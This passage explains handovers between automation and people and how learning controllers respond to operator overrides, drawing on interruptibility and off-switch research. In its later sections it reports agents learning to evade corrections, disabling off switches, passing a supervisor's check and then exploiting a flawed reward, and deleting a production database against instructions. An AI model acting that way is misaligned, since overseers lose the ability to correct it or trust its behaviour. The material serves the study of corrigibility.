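With 7 seconds of warning, about 8% of these drivers would not yet have steered or braked when the car reached its limit. The drivers in that experiment had no reason to hurry, so they might respond faster in an emergency. The estimate for the slowest drivers also depends heavily on the curve assumed for response times. A symmetrical bell curve would put 0.1% of drivers beyond 10 seconds, while the log-normal curve puts 1.2% there. An experiment with a few dozen people can't show which curve is right.

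Some drivers never respond, and studies usually leave them out of the average. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results can't establish a safe time budget.

### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

The main international rule on these handovers is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods while the driver does something else. The current version allows them at up to 130 km/h on roads with a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and UN records list 57 parties to it.

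When the system needs the driver, it issues a transition demand with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. The handover then follows a fixed timetable:

1. The car keeps driving itself. It may slow down, and it must switch off films and other entertainment on its built-in screens.
2. Within 4 seconds, the warning must become stronger and include a physical signal such as vibration.
3. If the driver hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand. A severe failure of the car or the system is the exception and allows the manoeuvre to start at once.
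4. The car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over while it slows.
5. After stopping, the car may not move again without manual input, and the system stays off until the next engine start.

The car must stop in the safest place it can reach. This may be the hard shoulder if the system can change lanes. Otherwise, the car stops in its own lane.

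A full handover that nobody answers takes up a lot of road. At 30 m/s, ten seconds of driving and a stop at 4 m/s² require

30 × 10 + 30² / (2 × 4) = 300 + 112.5 ≈ 413 m

For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue its demand early enough to complete this stop before it gets there.

An unexpected obstacle leaves less time for a handover. A system approved for 130 km/h must detect objects at least 150 m ahead, and at that speed the car covers the distance in about 4 seconds. The driver can't be given ten seconds to take over, so the regulation makes the car responsible for avoiding the collision. Braking at 5 m/s², it would stop in about 130 m. The driver is therefore the fallback only for continuing the drive beyond the system's limits.

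The regulation also covers drivers who grab the wheel before they understand the situation. When a driver takes the wheel in response to a transition demand, automatic control ends only if the car has also confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Once the system is off, no other function may automatically take over continuous steering or speed control. This prevents the confusion on the exit ramp, where the driver had cancelled automatic steering but the car kept controlling its speed.

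The rule may soon apply to fewer systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under a broader UN regulation on automated driving.

### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, eastern China, and caught fire. AFP (2025) reported that three college students died. The car had been in Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), a driver-assistance mode that manages speed and lane changes but requires the driver to supervise. Zhu's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* reports that roadworks had diverted traffic into the opposite carriageway.

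Xiaomi published a partial timeline from the car's data. Fortune (2025) reported that NOA had been on for less than 20 minutes and that the car had issued alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel. The car was travelling at 116 km/h when it detected an obstacle, gave a warning and began to slow down. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that the driver took over within a second of the warning, and that the car hit the barrier three seconds after that, still moving at 97 km/h.

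AFP wrote that the car handed control to the driver, while Zhu and KrASIA wrote that the driver took it. The difference may affect who is legally to blame, but the driver had the same amount of time either way.

The driver responded faster than most participants in takeover experiments, but still too late. The car travelled roughly 89 m in the three seconds after the takeover. Full braking on a dry road, at about 8 m/s², would stop a car from 116 km/h in 65 m, so a driver who braked fully and immediately could have stopped in time. But a driver who needed one more second to make sense of a diverted road in the dark would have travelled 32 m before braking and hit the barrier at about 40 km/h. These figures are rough because the published times are in whole seconds.

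A ten-second warning at that speed would have required 322 m. Regulation 157 does not require this of a system like NOA, because the United Nations regulates driver assistance separately, as partial automation. The driver of such a car is supposed to be watching already, so the rules treat a late warning as a reminder. After 20 uneventful minutes, watching requires the kind of sustained attention that Bainbridge doubted people could give.

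Shen reports in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* that authorities in Tongling set up a special investigation team. The published timeline is the company's own account.

China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on 7 September 2026 that clarifies who can be liable for accidents of this kind, as 刘 (2026) reports in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*. If a vehicle defect and a driver's mistake together cause an injury, the victim can claim compensation from both the driver and the manufacturer or seller. Courts can also order manufacturers to provide complete records of what the assistance system did. A mandatory safety standard for driver assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027.

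### Insulin pumps that kept handing back

Drivers may go months without a takeover request, but users of Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial automated insulin system, got them very often. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the pump in 2016. It switched from automatic to manual mode if glucose stayed above 300 mg/dL (16.7 mmol/L) for an hour, or above 250 mg/dL (13.9 mmol/L) for three hours. For some other problems, such as missing sensor readings, it delivered insulin at a fixed safe rate for up to 90 minutes before switching.

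The rule for high glucose is a clear case of Bainbridge's irony. Persistently high glucose may mean a blocked tube or a faulty sensor, so there was reason to stop trusting the automation. But the user had to take over when glucose was hardest to control, perhaps in the middle of the night.

Stone, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that the median user among 3,141 early users spent about 81% of the time in automatic mode, which left about four and a half hours a day outside it. In *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world*, Berget, Messer and colleagues (2020) followed 92 children and young adults in ordinary clinics, whose share of time in automatic mode fell from about two thirds in the first month to about half in the sixth. These percentages don't give the number of exits from automatic mode, since one long interruption can take up as much time as ten short ones.

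*One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 users aged 9 to 61. By three months, 22 (28%) had stopped using automatic mode, and at 12 months 26 (33%) had. Sixteen of those 26 blamed problems with the sensor, which needed regular calibration with finger-prick tests. More time in automatic mode was associated with better long-term glucose control, so the people who stopped using it may have lost a benefit. Medtronic designed a later model, the 780G, to leave automatic mode less often.

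### Closed-loop ventilators

The main job of a closed-loop ventilator is to compensate for disturbances such as a worsening illness or stiffer lungs, as von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues (2020) explain in *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation*. This compensation can hide a patient's decline from the person who takes over. Suppose a patient's lungs deteriorate overnight and the ventilator raises the oxygen it delivers from 40% to 70% to keep the blood oxygen reading at its target. A nurse who looks only at that reading will think the patient is stable and, if the automation then stops, will take over a patient who is much sicker than expected.

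Trials suggest that the automation saves staff some work. *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings* (Goossen, Schultz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 51 randomised trials of six commercial systems. Only 16 reported any measure of workload, such as manual adjustments, alarms or blood tests. Fifteen of those favoured closed-loop ventilation and one found no difference. None measured the staff's total workload in detail, so staff could have spent the time they saved on monitoring the system.

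The evidence on safety is thinner. About half the trials reported what Goossen and colleagues counted as a safety result, but it was often an indirect measure, such as the time a patient's oxygen level spent in a safe range. Trials seldom reported adverse events, and Goossen and colleagues suspect that researchers either didn't record them systematically or left them out of their reports.

Handovers get little attention. In one trial of PAV+, a system that amplifies the patient's own breathing effort, staff had to switch off the automated mode for a large proportion of patients because of heavy sedation, rapid breathing and strong breathing effort. Goossen and colleagues judged that this didn't endanger the patients, but they ask future trials to report why staff discontinue a mode. Trials that report a low number of manual interventions would be more informative if they also reported how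 often the automation stopped, who noticed, and how the patient was ten minutes later.

### When a plant optimiser trips

An optimiser in a plant can trip, or shut itself off, because a sensor fails, a server crashes or a calculation has no acceptable solution. The ordinary feedback loops keep running and bumpless transfer prevents a sudden jump in the settings, so there may be little disturbance at first. But the operator takes over a plant that was set up to suit control by the optimiser.

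That usually means a plant close to its limits, because the cheapest operating point tends to lie there. Suppose the AI has been holding the building's chilled water at 9 °C with one chiller running, and the highest acceptable temperature is 9.5 °C. It trips on a warming afternoon, just before it would have started a second chiller. The building now produces 200 kW more heat than the first chiller can remove. If the pipes hold 50 m³ of water, warming that water by 1 °C takes about 209,000 kJ, so the temperature rises by 1 °C every

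209,000 / 200 ≈ 1,050 seconds, or about 17 minutes

The operator has roughly 9 minutes before the water passes its limit. If the second chiller needs 10 minutes to start, the operator can't bring it on in time. With the water at 7 °C, the operator would have had about 44 minutes. The AI therefore saved energy partly by leaving the operator less time to take over.

The operator may also inherit a fault that the AI had hidden. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. A chiller with a dirty heat exchanger might keep making 9 °C water because the AI has been steadily increasing the pump speed. The temperature on the screen looks normal, and the sign of the fault is the rising pump speed.

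A useful handover screen would show why the AI stopped, the plant's current state, how long the operator has to act and what to do first. At a chiller plant, for example, it could read: "AI off since 15:10, humidity sensor failed. One chiller running at full load. Water reaches 9.5 °C in 9 minutes. Start chiller 2 now." It should also list the settings that moved furthest from normal in the past day. A learned controller with a dozen settings may have changed many of them together, and an operator who restores them one at a time could pass through combinations that work worse than either the original settings or the AI's.

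### Comparing the remedies

The most obvious improvement is to warn the driver earlier, which works best for limits known in advance. A map of current roadworks could warn a driver half a kilometre before a diversion, well beyond the range of the car's cameras. But Liang and colleagues found that extra time eventually stops helping. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time from the traffic, the controls and a camera on the driver, then adding a buffer. The prediction would have to work for the slowest drivers, who are the hardest to predict and most need the extra time.

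A gradual transfer gives the person time to recover the feel of the controls. Regulation 157 allows a car to reduce its steering support step by step after the driver takes over, and a plant could return its settings to the operator in groups, starting with the slowest to change. This helps the person stabilise the system more than it helps them regain awareness of the situation. Control is partly shared during the transfer, so the operator needs to see which settings are still automatic. A gradual transfer also takes time, which the driver in Anhui didn't have.

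An automatic fallback is the only one of these remedies that works when nobody responds. It has to suit the process. A car can stop, though stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. A ventilator must keep the patient breathing. An insulin pump can deliver a fixed rate, but that rate is safe only until conditions change. For the chilled water, the local controller could start the second chiller and move to 7 °C as soon as the AI trips. Once the water had cooled, the operator taking over would have 44 minutes to spare. This would waste some electricity, but designers can reduce the waste by requiring the AI to keep enough margin for the fallback to work.

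Regular manual practice is the only one of these remedies that addresses the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that would be too risky. In 2013 the FAA similarly encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions. The results from the 747 simulator suggest that practice should include diagnosis and planning as well as handling the controls. For a chiller operator, a simulated hot afternoon with a failed sensor and a dirty heat exchanger would be better practice than running the chiller by hand on a mild morning, which covers only the easy part of the job. The exercise would stop the AI and leave the operator to find out what it had been compensating for.

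## Training a controller to defer

An AI controller defers when it lets a person's command stand and does not work around it. If the controller learns from experience, it also learns from being overridden. A priority ranking such as BACnet's can stop the AI from overwriting an operator's setpoint, but what the AI requests later depends on how its training accounts for the override.

### How a controller learns to ask for more

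Suppose the operators of a chilled-water plant distrust warm water and always lower the AI's request by 2 °C. The AI's reward takes account of energy use and complaints, and it is highest when the water is at 9 °C:

| AI requests | Operators apply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 °C | 5 °C | 2 |
| 9 °C | 7 °C | 5 |
| 11 °C | 9 °C | 8 |
| 13 °C | 11 °C | 4 |

If the training program credits each reward to the AI's request, 11 °C appears to be the best choice, so the AI learns to ask for it. The operators trim the request to 9 °C, and their correction no longer has any effect. This can happen without anyone designing the AI to resist them, because ordinary reinforcement learning finds the requests that earn the most reward and treats a predictable operator as part of the plant.

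Learning to compensate for an offset can be useful. When a chiller's sensor read 2 °F too high in the BCOOLER trials, the controller learned to set the chiller 2 °F higher. The rewards alone can't show whether an offset comes from a faulty sensor or from a person who wants colder water.

The program can instead credit each reward to the applied value. The reward of 8 then counts towards 9 °C, so the AI keeps requesting 9 °C and the operators keep lowering it to 7 °C. The AI still needs some experience of 9 °C water, which it could get by occasionally requesting 11 °C as a trial. This controller doesn't evade the correction or learn from it.

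### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, which earns the robot nothing. Ignoring the walk, a trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the outdoor job. Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is not a solution, because it is likely to introduce another bias.

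They call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it during training, it eventually acts as though nobody would interrupt it again. Some standard algorithms already have this property. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, it moves that estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here *r* is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and *s′* is the new state. The maximum is over the next actions *a′*, so Q-learning values the new state as if the best next action will happen, even if a person usually steps in there. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action that did happen next:

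r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. If people often stop a robot outdoors, for example, Sarsa gives being outdoors a low value and the robot learns to avoid it. They repair Sarsa with a small change, replacing the action actually taken with one drawn from the robot's own policy in its update.

The proof requires the robot to keep experiencing the results of its own actions, so early in training the stop button can't work every time. Under one proposed schedule, with its constant set to 1, the button works at least 90% of the time after 100 visits to a state and 99% after 10,000. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable but slows learning. No plant could accept a stop button that sometimes fails, so a designer would have to make every override take effect and get the missing experience from a simulator.

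Orseau and Armstrong also leave planned interruptions for later work. If maintenance will stop a chiller at 02:00, the AI should prepare, perhaps by cooling the building beforehand. A controller that assumes it will never be interrupted won't prepare.

### Modified-action decision processes

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. It takes for granted that the action the policy chooses is the one that happens. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop this assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function

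P_A(a | π, s)

which is the probability that action *a* takes effect in state *s* when the controller's policy is π. If nobody interferes, this is just the policy's own probability of choosing *a*. For the operators who trim every request, it puts all the probability on the request minus 2 °C. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who checks what the controller would do elsewhere before letting it proceed.

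Langlois and Everitt compare four algorithms, which differ in what they assume will happen next:

| Algorithm | Assumed next action | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one available | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the controller's own policy | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one that took effect | Avoids states where they are likely |
| Evolution strategies | None; compares whole policies by total reward | Avoids them in any way that pays |

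The results for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa hold only if the program records the applied action. If it records the requested action instead, even Q-learning adapts to the override, as in the example where the AI asks for 11 °C.

An experiment with a flawed reward shows how far the adaptation can go. An agent could work in a simulation or for real, and in either case it could complete the task or exploit the flaw. Completing the task earned 0 in simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 in simulation and 3 for real. Before real work, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in the simulation and aborted the job, with a penalty of 3, if the policy exploited the flaw there.

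Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose real work and tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and received a reward of 1. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which completed the task in simulation, passed the check and then exploited the flaw in real work. Each algorithm's result was the same in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt describe the two lowest-scoring algorithms as arguably preferable, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

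They also used two small grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments. In the first, a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent stepped on a button that disabled the off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not press the button, while the other two algorithms did. In the second, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made the agent's later movements partly random. This time Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa wrongly drank the whisky, because they did not account for this loss of control.

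A designer has to decide which changes the controller should adapt to. The program should record the requested position when a valve sticks, so that the controller learns to compensate, but the applied value when an operator overrides the controller. The log shows the source of each change, and therefore which case applies.

### The off-switch game

An agent that ignores overrides has no reason to prevent them, but it also has no reason to seek a person's judgement. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for conditions that give an agent that reason. In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. The person knows what the action is worth and, if the robot waits, either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

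Suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −6 otherwise. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0

A person who never errs allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, they block some good actions and allow some bad ones. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 6 = 1.44

The robot still does better by deferring. Now suppose it is 95% sure that the action is good:

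| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect person | Defer to a person who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.44 |
| 0.95 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.98 |

Deferring to a perfect person is still best, but the robot now does better by acting than by deferring to the person who errs. Deferring to that person prevents bad actions, but these have become rare, and it also blocks some of the good actions that are now common. With these payoffs and this person, the robot should defer when the chance of a good action is between 27% and 86%. It should act above that range and switch itself off below it.

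Deferring is still worth less than acting here under the more realistic assumption, made by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. By their formula, a person who wrongly blocks the +4 action 20% of the time wrongly allows the −6 action only 11% of the time. At 95% certainty, deferring is then worth 3.01, compared with 3.5 for acting without deferring.

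For a bell-shaped belief about the action's value, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive the advantage of deferring over the next best choice:

advantage = σ² · k − |μ| · c

Here *k* measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the robot has no uncertainty, σ is 0 and it gains nothing by deferring.

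### When the controller is sure of itself

The AI in the chilled-water example could be 95% sure that 9 °C is best because its model doesn't include the damp laboratory. A missing sensor doesn't make the model's predictions less confident. By the game's logic, the AI would then have the strongest case for ignoring the operator in a situation where the operator knows more.

One reply is to correct the AI's confidence. Suppose that in past disagreements of this kind, the AI was 95% sure but was right only 70% of the time. With 0.7 in the calculation, acting is worth 1.0 and deferring to the person who errs is worth 1.88, so deferring is better again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend representing uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

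However, if the AI's uncertainty is accurate, it will shrink as the AI learns, and so will the AI's reason to defer. The game also makes the person's decision the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

Another reply is to make deference independent of the AI's estimates. Restricting the AI's account to its own priority level does this without changing the AI. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead tries to do it by rewriting an agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates to that goal. In a grid world with a button that blocked shutdown signals, agents with the rewritten goal usually behaved as intended, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In another experiment, language models had to write code that passed a series of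 tests. Telling a model that its goal was the rewritten version stopped it from trying to avoid shutdown when it cheated on the tests.

A controller that always defers will defer even to people who shouldn't be in charge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. A designer can handle that case by deciding in advance whose commands the car will obey. This is safer than letting the car judge each passenger's competence, because a car that overrates its own driving would underrate adults who disagree with it.

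### Learning from a robot's supervisor

An algorithm that ignores a person's overrides discards data it could learn from. In learning from interventions, the person's action replaces the policy's while the person is in control, and the algorithm uses that action as training data.

In *SHaRe-RL*, Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to plug in industrial connectors with 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance. An operator first guided the arm through 20 demonstrations, then could hold down a button to move it by hand during three hours of training. The learning program drew half of each batch of data from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own training. Its reward came from a classifier that recognised a finished connection.

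| Method | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| SHaRe-RL | 100% | 3.5 s |
| Same method, no interventions | 45% | 7.5 s |
| Same method, no interventions or demonstrations | 35% | 7.9 s |
| Imitating the operator | 80% | 7.4 s |
| Learning with interventions, but without a pre-planned sequence of steps | 65% | 7.4 s |
| Human expert | 100% | 4.5 s |

Interventions more than doubled the success rate. The program that only imitated the operator stopped improving when it was about as good as the operator. People tended to align the connector in one direction at a time, whereas SHaRe-RL learned to correct several at once and became faster than the expert. It could do this because it was rewarded for success however the arm achieved it.

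By the end of training, the operator no longer intervened. Separate trials without interventions confirmed that the robot had learned the task, so this fall in interventions is easier to interpret than the one at Yokogawa's gas plant. The evidence is still limited. With two training runs per method and 20 test insertions each, the tests could have missed a failure rate of a few per cent.

Besides correcting the arm, operators could deliberately move it into a rare failure so that it would learn to recover. A program that treated every human action as correct would learn to cause the failure.

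### Learning from a thermostat

A robot and its supervisor agree on what counts as a finished connection, but a building's controller may have no evidence of what people want except their overrides. In *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, Liang, de Nijs and colleagues (2025) simulated a home in Melbourne where an AI switched the heating or cooling on or off every 15 minutes. The occupants could override it, and their choice took effect at once. The AI's inputs included the electricity price and any overrides from the past four hours, but not the occupants' preferred temperature of 22 °C.

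The simulated occupants became more likely to object as the temperature moved away from 22 °C. When the AI's choice was making things worse, the chance of an override in each 15 minutes was

((temperature − 22) / 3)²

up to a maximum of 1. This gives 11% at 1 °C from the target and 44% at 2 °C. Overrides reduced the AI's reward, and recent ones counted most. In the published formula the penalty depends on earlier overrides, so an isolated one costs nothing. If people were at home and did not object, the AI received a small bonus.

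The AI learned to cut electricity costs with few overrides, but the home was less comfortable than with an ordinary thermostat set to 22 °C:

| | Occupied time more than 3 °C from target | Average distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from overrides | 10.24% | 1.82 °C |
| Ordinary thermostat | 3.13% | 0.49 °C |
| Optimiser with perfect forecasts | 0% | 1.60 °C |

The comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage, because the thermostat was given the target and the AI's figures include versions in which comfort had little weight. Still, the temperatures don't support the paper's claim that the method maintained or improved comfort.

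The experimenters also tested occupants who were less likely to respond, lowering the maximum chance of an override from 100% to 50%. The measured total cost fell slightly because fewer overrides counted as less discomfort, so a controller scored this way does better when people give up overriding it.

Penalising overrides also gives an AI a reason to prevent them. The program used proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes such methods as not safely interruptible without modification. In this simulation the AI could affect the occupants only through the temperature, so its main way to avoid overrides was to keep them comfortable. An AI that also controlled the thermostat's screen could prevent overrides by making the override button harder to find. Designers should keep the button out of the AI's control and measure comfort separately, for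 instance with occasional surveys.

### What an override should teach

When an operator changes 9 °C to 6 °C, the AI should let the change stand whatever the reason. What it should learn depends on the reason:

| Reason for the override | Likely sign | What the AI should learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Preference:** staff want drier air than the AI provides | Different operators make the same change in similar conditions | Choose a lower temperature in those conditions |
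| **Hidden information:** a laboratory is damp | The changes coincide with something the AI can't measure | Keep 9 °C for other days, and request a humidity sensor |
| **Mistake:** the operator meant to adjust another chiller | The operator soon reverses the change | Nothing about the best temperature; the screen may need clearer labels |

Suppose operators choose 6 °C on 5 afternoons out of 50, all when the laboratory is damp, and accept 9 °C on the other 45. An AI that treats the overrides as a general preference might move to the average:

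(45 × 9 + 5 × 6) / 50 = 8.7 °C

This wastes electricity on 45 afternoons and leaves the laboratory damp on five. With a humidity sensor, the AI could learn when to use each temperature. Without one, it should keep its 9 °C setting and expect the operator to override it on damp days. A short note from the operator could explain the reason after a single override, while finding it statistically might take months of overrides.

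*PowerLens* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model system that adjusts 18 settings on an Android phone, such as screen brightness and location accuracy, to save battery, and learns from the user's changes to them. After each adjustment, ordinary code compares the phone's settings with the ones the system applied. If the user has changed one, the system locks the user's value and gives it priority over everything the system has learned.

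The system yields to an override faster than it learns from it. While the phone is idle, a language model looks for patterns in the overrides and gradually turns repeated ones into rules for a particular activity, battery level and time of day. A user who keeps brightening the screen for videos on the train can have a different rule for reading in bed. Feng and colleagues report that the preferences settled within three to five days and that the system used 38.8% less energy than standard Android. Requiring repetition keeps a single slip from becoming a rule, but it doesn't show whether repeated overrides reflect a preference or information the system lacks. For example, a user who brightens the screen every lunchtime may be sitting in the sun.

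### Penalties for unusual setpoints

A designer can also reduce overrides by training the AI to avoid surprising people. One method penalises each change, for example by the square of its size in degrees. Moving the water from 7 °C to 9 °C in one step then incurs a penalty of 4, while two steps of 1 °C incur a total of 2. This favours gradual changes, which give an operator time to notice and object, but it also slows the AI's response when the plant needs a large change.

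A different penalty applies to departures from what operators usually do. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe a system by Liveline Technologies that chooses setpoints in car-parts factories. It trains several policies in a simulation of the process and picks the one with the highest score:

score = 0.3 · reward + 0.2 · stability − 0.5 · |departure|

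The departure is the average difference between the policy's setpoints and those recorded in production. Suppose all three measures run from 0 to 1. A policy with a reward of 0.9, a stability of 0.9 and a departure of 0.5 scores 0.20. A more conventional policy, with values of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, scores 0.30 and ranks higher, although it controls the process less well.

When the company removed the penalty at one factory for six months, operators overrode 23% of the policies, all of which had met the technical requirements. This is weaker evidence for the penalty than it appears, because 23% of the 15 policies tested is not a whole number, and Gu and colleagues give no override rate for policies chosen with the penalty. By the company's own figures, the penalised policies controlled the process 10% to 25% more steadily than a well-tuned PID controller, so staying close to normal practice still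 left room for improvement.

The formula averages the differences before taking the absolute value, so a policy that is 5 °C too high half the time and 5 °C too low the other half has a departure of zero. Averaging the absolute differences would fix this. A more basic problem is that the penalty preserves operators' bad habits along with their good ones. If operators have always run a chiller colder than necessary, an AI with a heavy penalty will do the same, and the absence of overrides will make that look like success.

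### The cost of deferring too much

An AI that asks permission for every change takes up the operator time it was meant to save. At one request every 15 minutes, an operator would receive 96 a day and, at half a minute each, spend 48 minutes on them. The operator would probably start approving them without looking. In the off-switch game, deferring to someone who approves everything has the same value as acting at once, which was 0 in the first example, so the requests would delay changes without adding any protection.

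In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justified increased its incentive to defer to a person but reduced its value to that person. The loss in value was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Much of this loss comes from waiting for approval, which is separate from yielding to an override. The game combines the two, since a robot that acts at once also bypasses the person. In a building, the AI can set the water to 9 °C without asking and still yield when the operator enters 6 °C, because an hour of slightly warm water is easy to reverse. The AI should ask before giving an injection, which can't be undone. Yielding to a mistaken operator also causes losses, but the AI can reduce them by showing the operator the losses it expects from the override.

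Too much deference also makes a system easy to exploit, but people cannot stop a system that never defers. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) presents a benchmark of how far one user instruction moves a language model away from the action it would otherwise prefer, and applies it to 12 models from six providers. For a shared setpoint, part of the solution is a login outside the model that establishes who is giving the command and which variables that person may change.

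### Language-model agents whose user changes a value

Language-model agents have a further weakness because they usually receive an override, such as "keep the water at 6 °C", as text alongside sensor readings and their own notes. Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structured Authority Injection* that such instructions lose influence as newer text accumulates. An agent might comply at 14:15 and return to 9 °C by the evening, although nobody has cancelled the override.

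The proposed remedy resembles a priority array for instructions. The operator fills in a form with fixed fields, a program checks it, and the instruction appears at the top of every prompt until it expires or someone removes it. Limits on what the agent may do rank above changes in urgency, which rank above general strategy. The agent can read these entries but can't edit them.

Tran and colleagues tested this on nine models directing simulated robots. In a scenario where an urgent task appeared partway through, six models completed more tasks with the structured instruction, and one already completed them all without it. The other two got much worse, falling from 80% to 17% and from 80% to zero. Each result comes from five runs, and several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. The comparison runs had no operator instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the structured instruction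 works better than a plain sentence.

Changing an instruction while a model is reasoning can cause other errors. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that models could behave unpredictably after an interruption or an update, and sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence. When a person changes a setpoint, an agent that controls equipment should therefore discard any unfinished calculation and start again from the new value.

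Agents can also break an instruction that is still in force. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, includes a case in which a user told Replit's coding agent to make no changes. The agent ran destructive commands anyway and deleted a production database. Permissions that blocked such commands would have protected the database whether or not the agent followed its instructions.

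Even an agent that obeys a correction at once may not be able to carry it out in full. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that each irreversible action reduces the set of outcomes an agent can still reach. An agent can restore a setpoint it has changed, but it can't refill a tank it has vented by obeying a late order to stop. Before an irreversible step, the agent should check for new commands and leave the operator enough time to give one.

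## Making the AI's intentions readable

An AI controller that defers to its operator still depends on the operator to notice when it is about to do something wrong. Legibility is how easily a person can tell what the AI is trying to do from its behaviour and displays. Much of the research concerns robots, whose movements people can watch.

### Legible and predictable movement

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separate two properties that are easy to confuse. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer expects once they know the goal. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. In symbols:

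predictable: high P(path | goal)

legible: high P(goal | path so far)

Their model observer assumes that the robot moves efficiently, so a path that would be a detour on the way to an object counts as evidence against that object. For a robot that started at S and has reached Q,

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) · exp(−extra cost)

The extra cost is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost from Q to the goal, minus the lowest cost from S to the goal.

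Suppose a robot's hand is reaching for a cup that stands 40 cm ahead and 9 cm to the left. A box stands 40 cm ahead and 9 cm to the right, so both are 41 cm away. Count each extra centimetre as one unit of cost, and treat the two objects as equally likely at first. After 10 cm of movement, the observer's belief depends on the direction the hand took:

| First 10 cm | Extra distance if the goal is the cup | Extra distance if the goal is the box | Probability of the cup | Whole path to the cup |
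|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the cup | 0 cm | 1.2 cm | 78% | 41.0 cm |
| Angled further left (6 cm left, 8 cm ahead) | 1.1 cm | 4.3 cm | 96% | 42.1 cm |
| Directly sideways | 9.0 cm | 13.3 cm | 99% | 50.0 cm |

On the straight path, the hand would have to travel about 19 cm before the observer was 96% sure. On the angled path, it would have to travel only 10 cm, and the whole path is only 1.1 cm longer. The angled path is less predictable, though. An observer who already knew the robot was reaching for the cup would consider it about a third as probable as the straight one. To score a whole movement, the method averages the true goal's probability along the path, giving the early part more weight.

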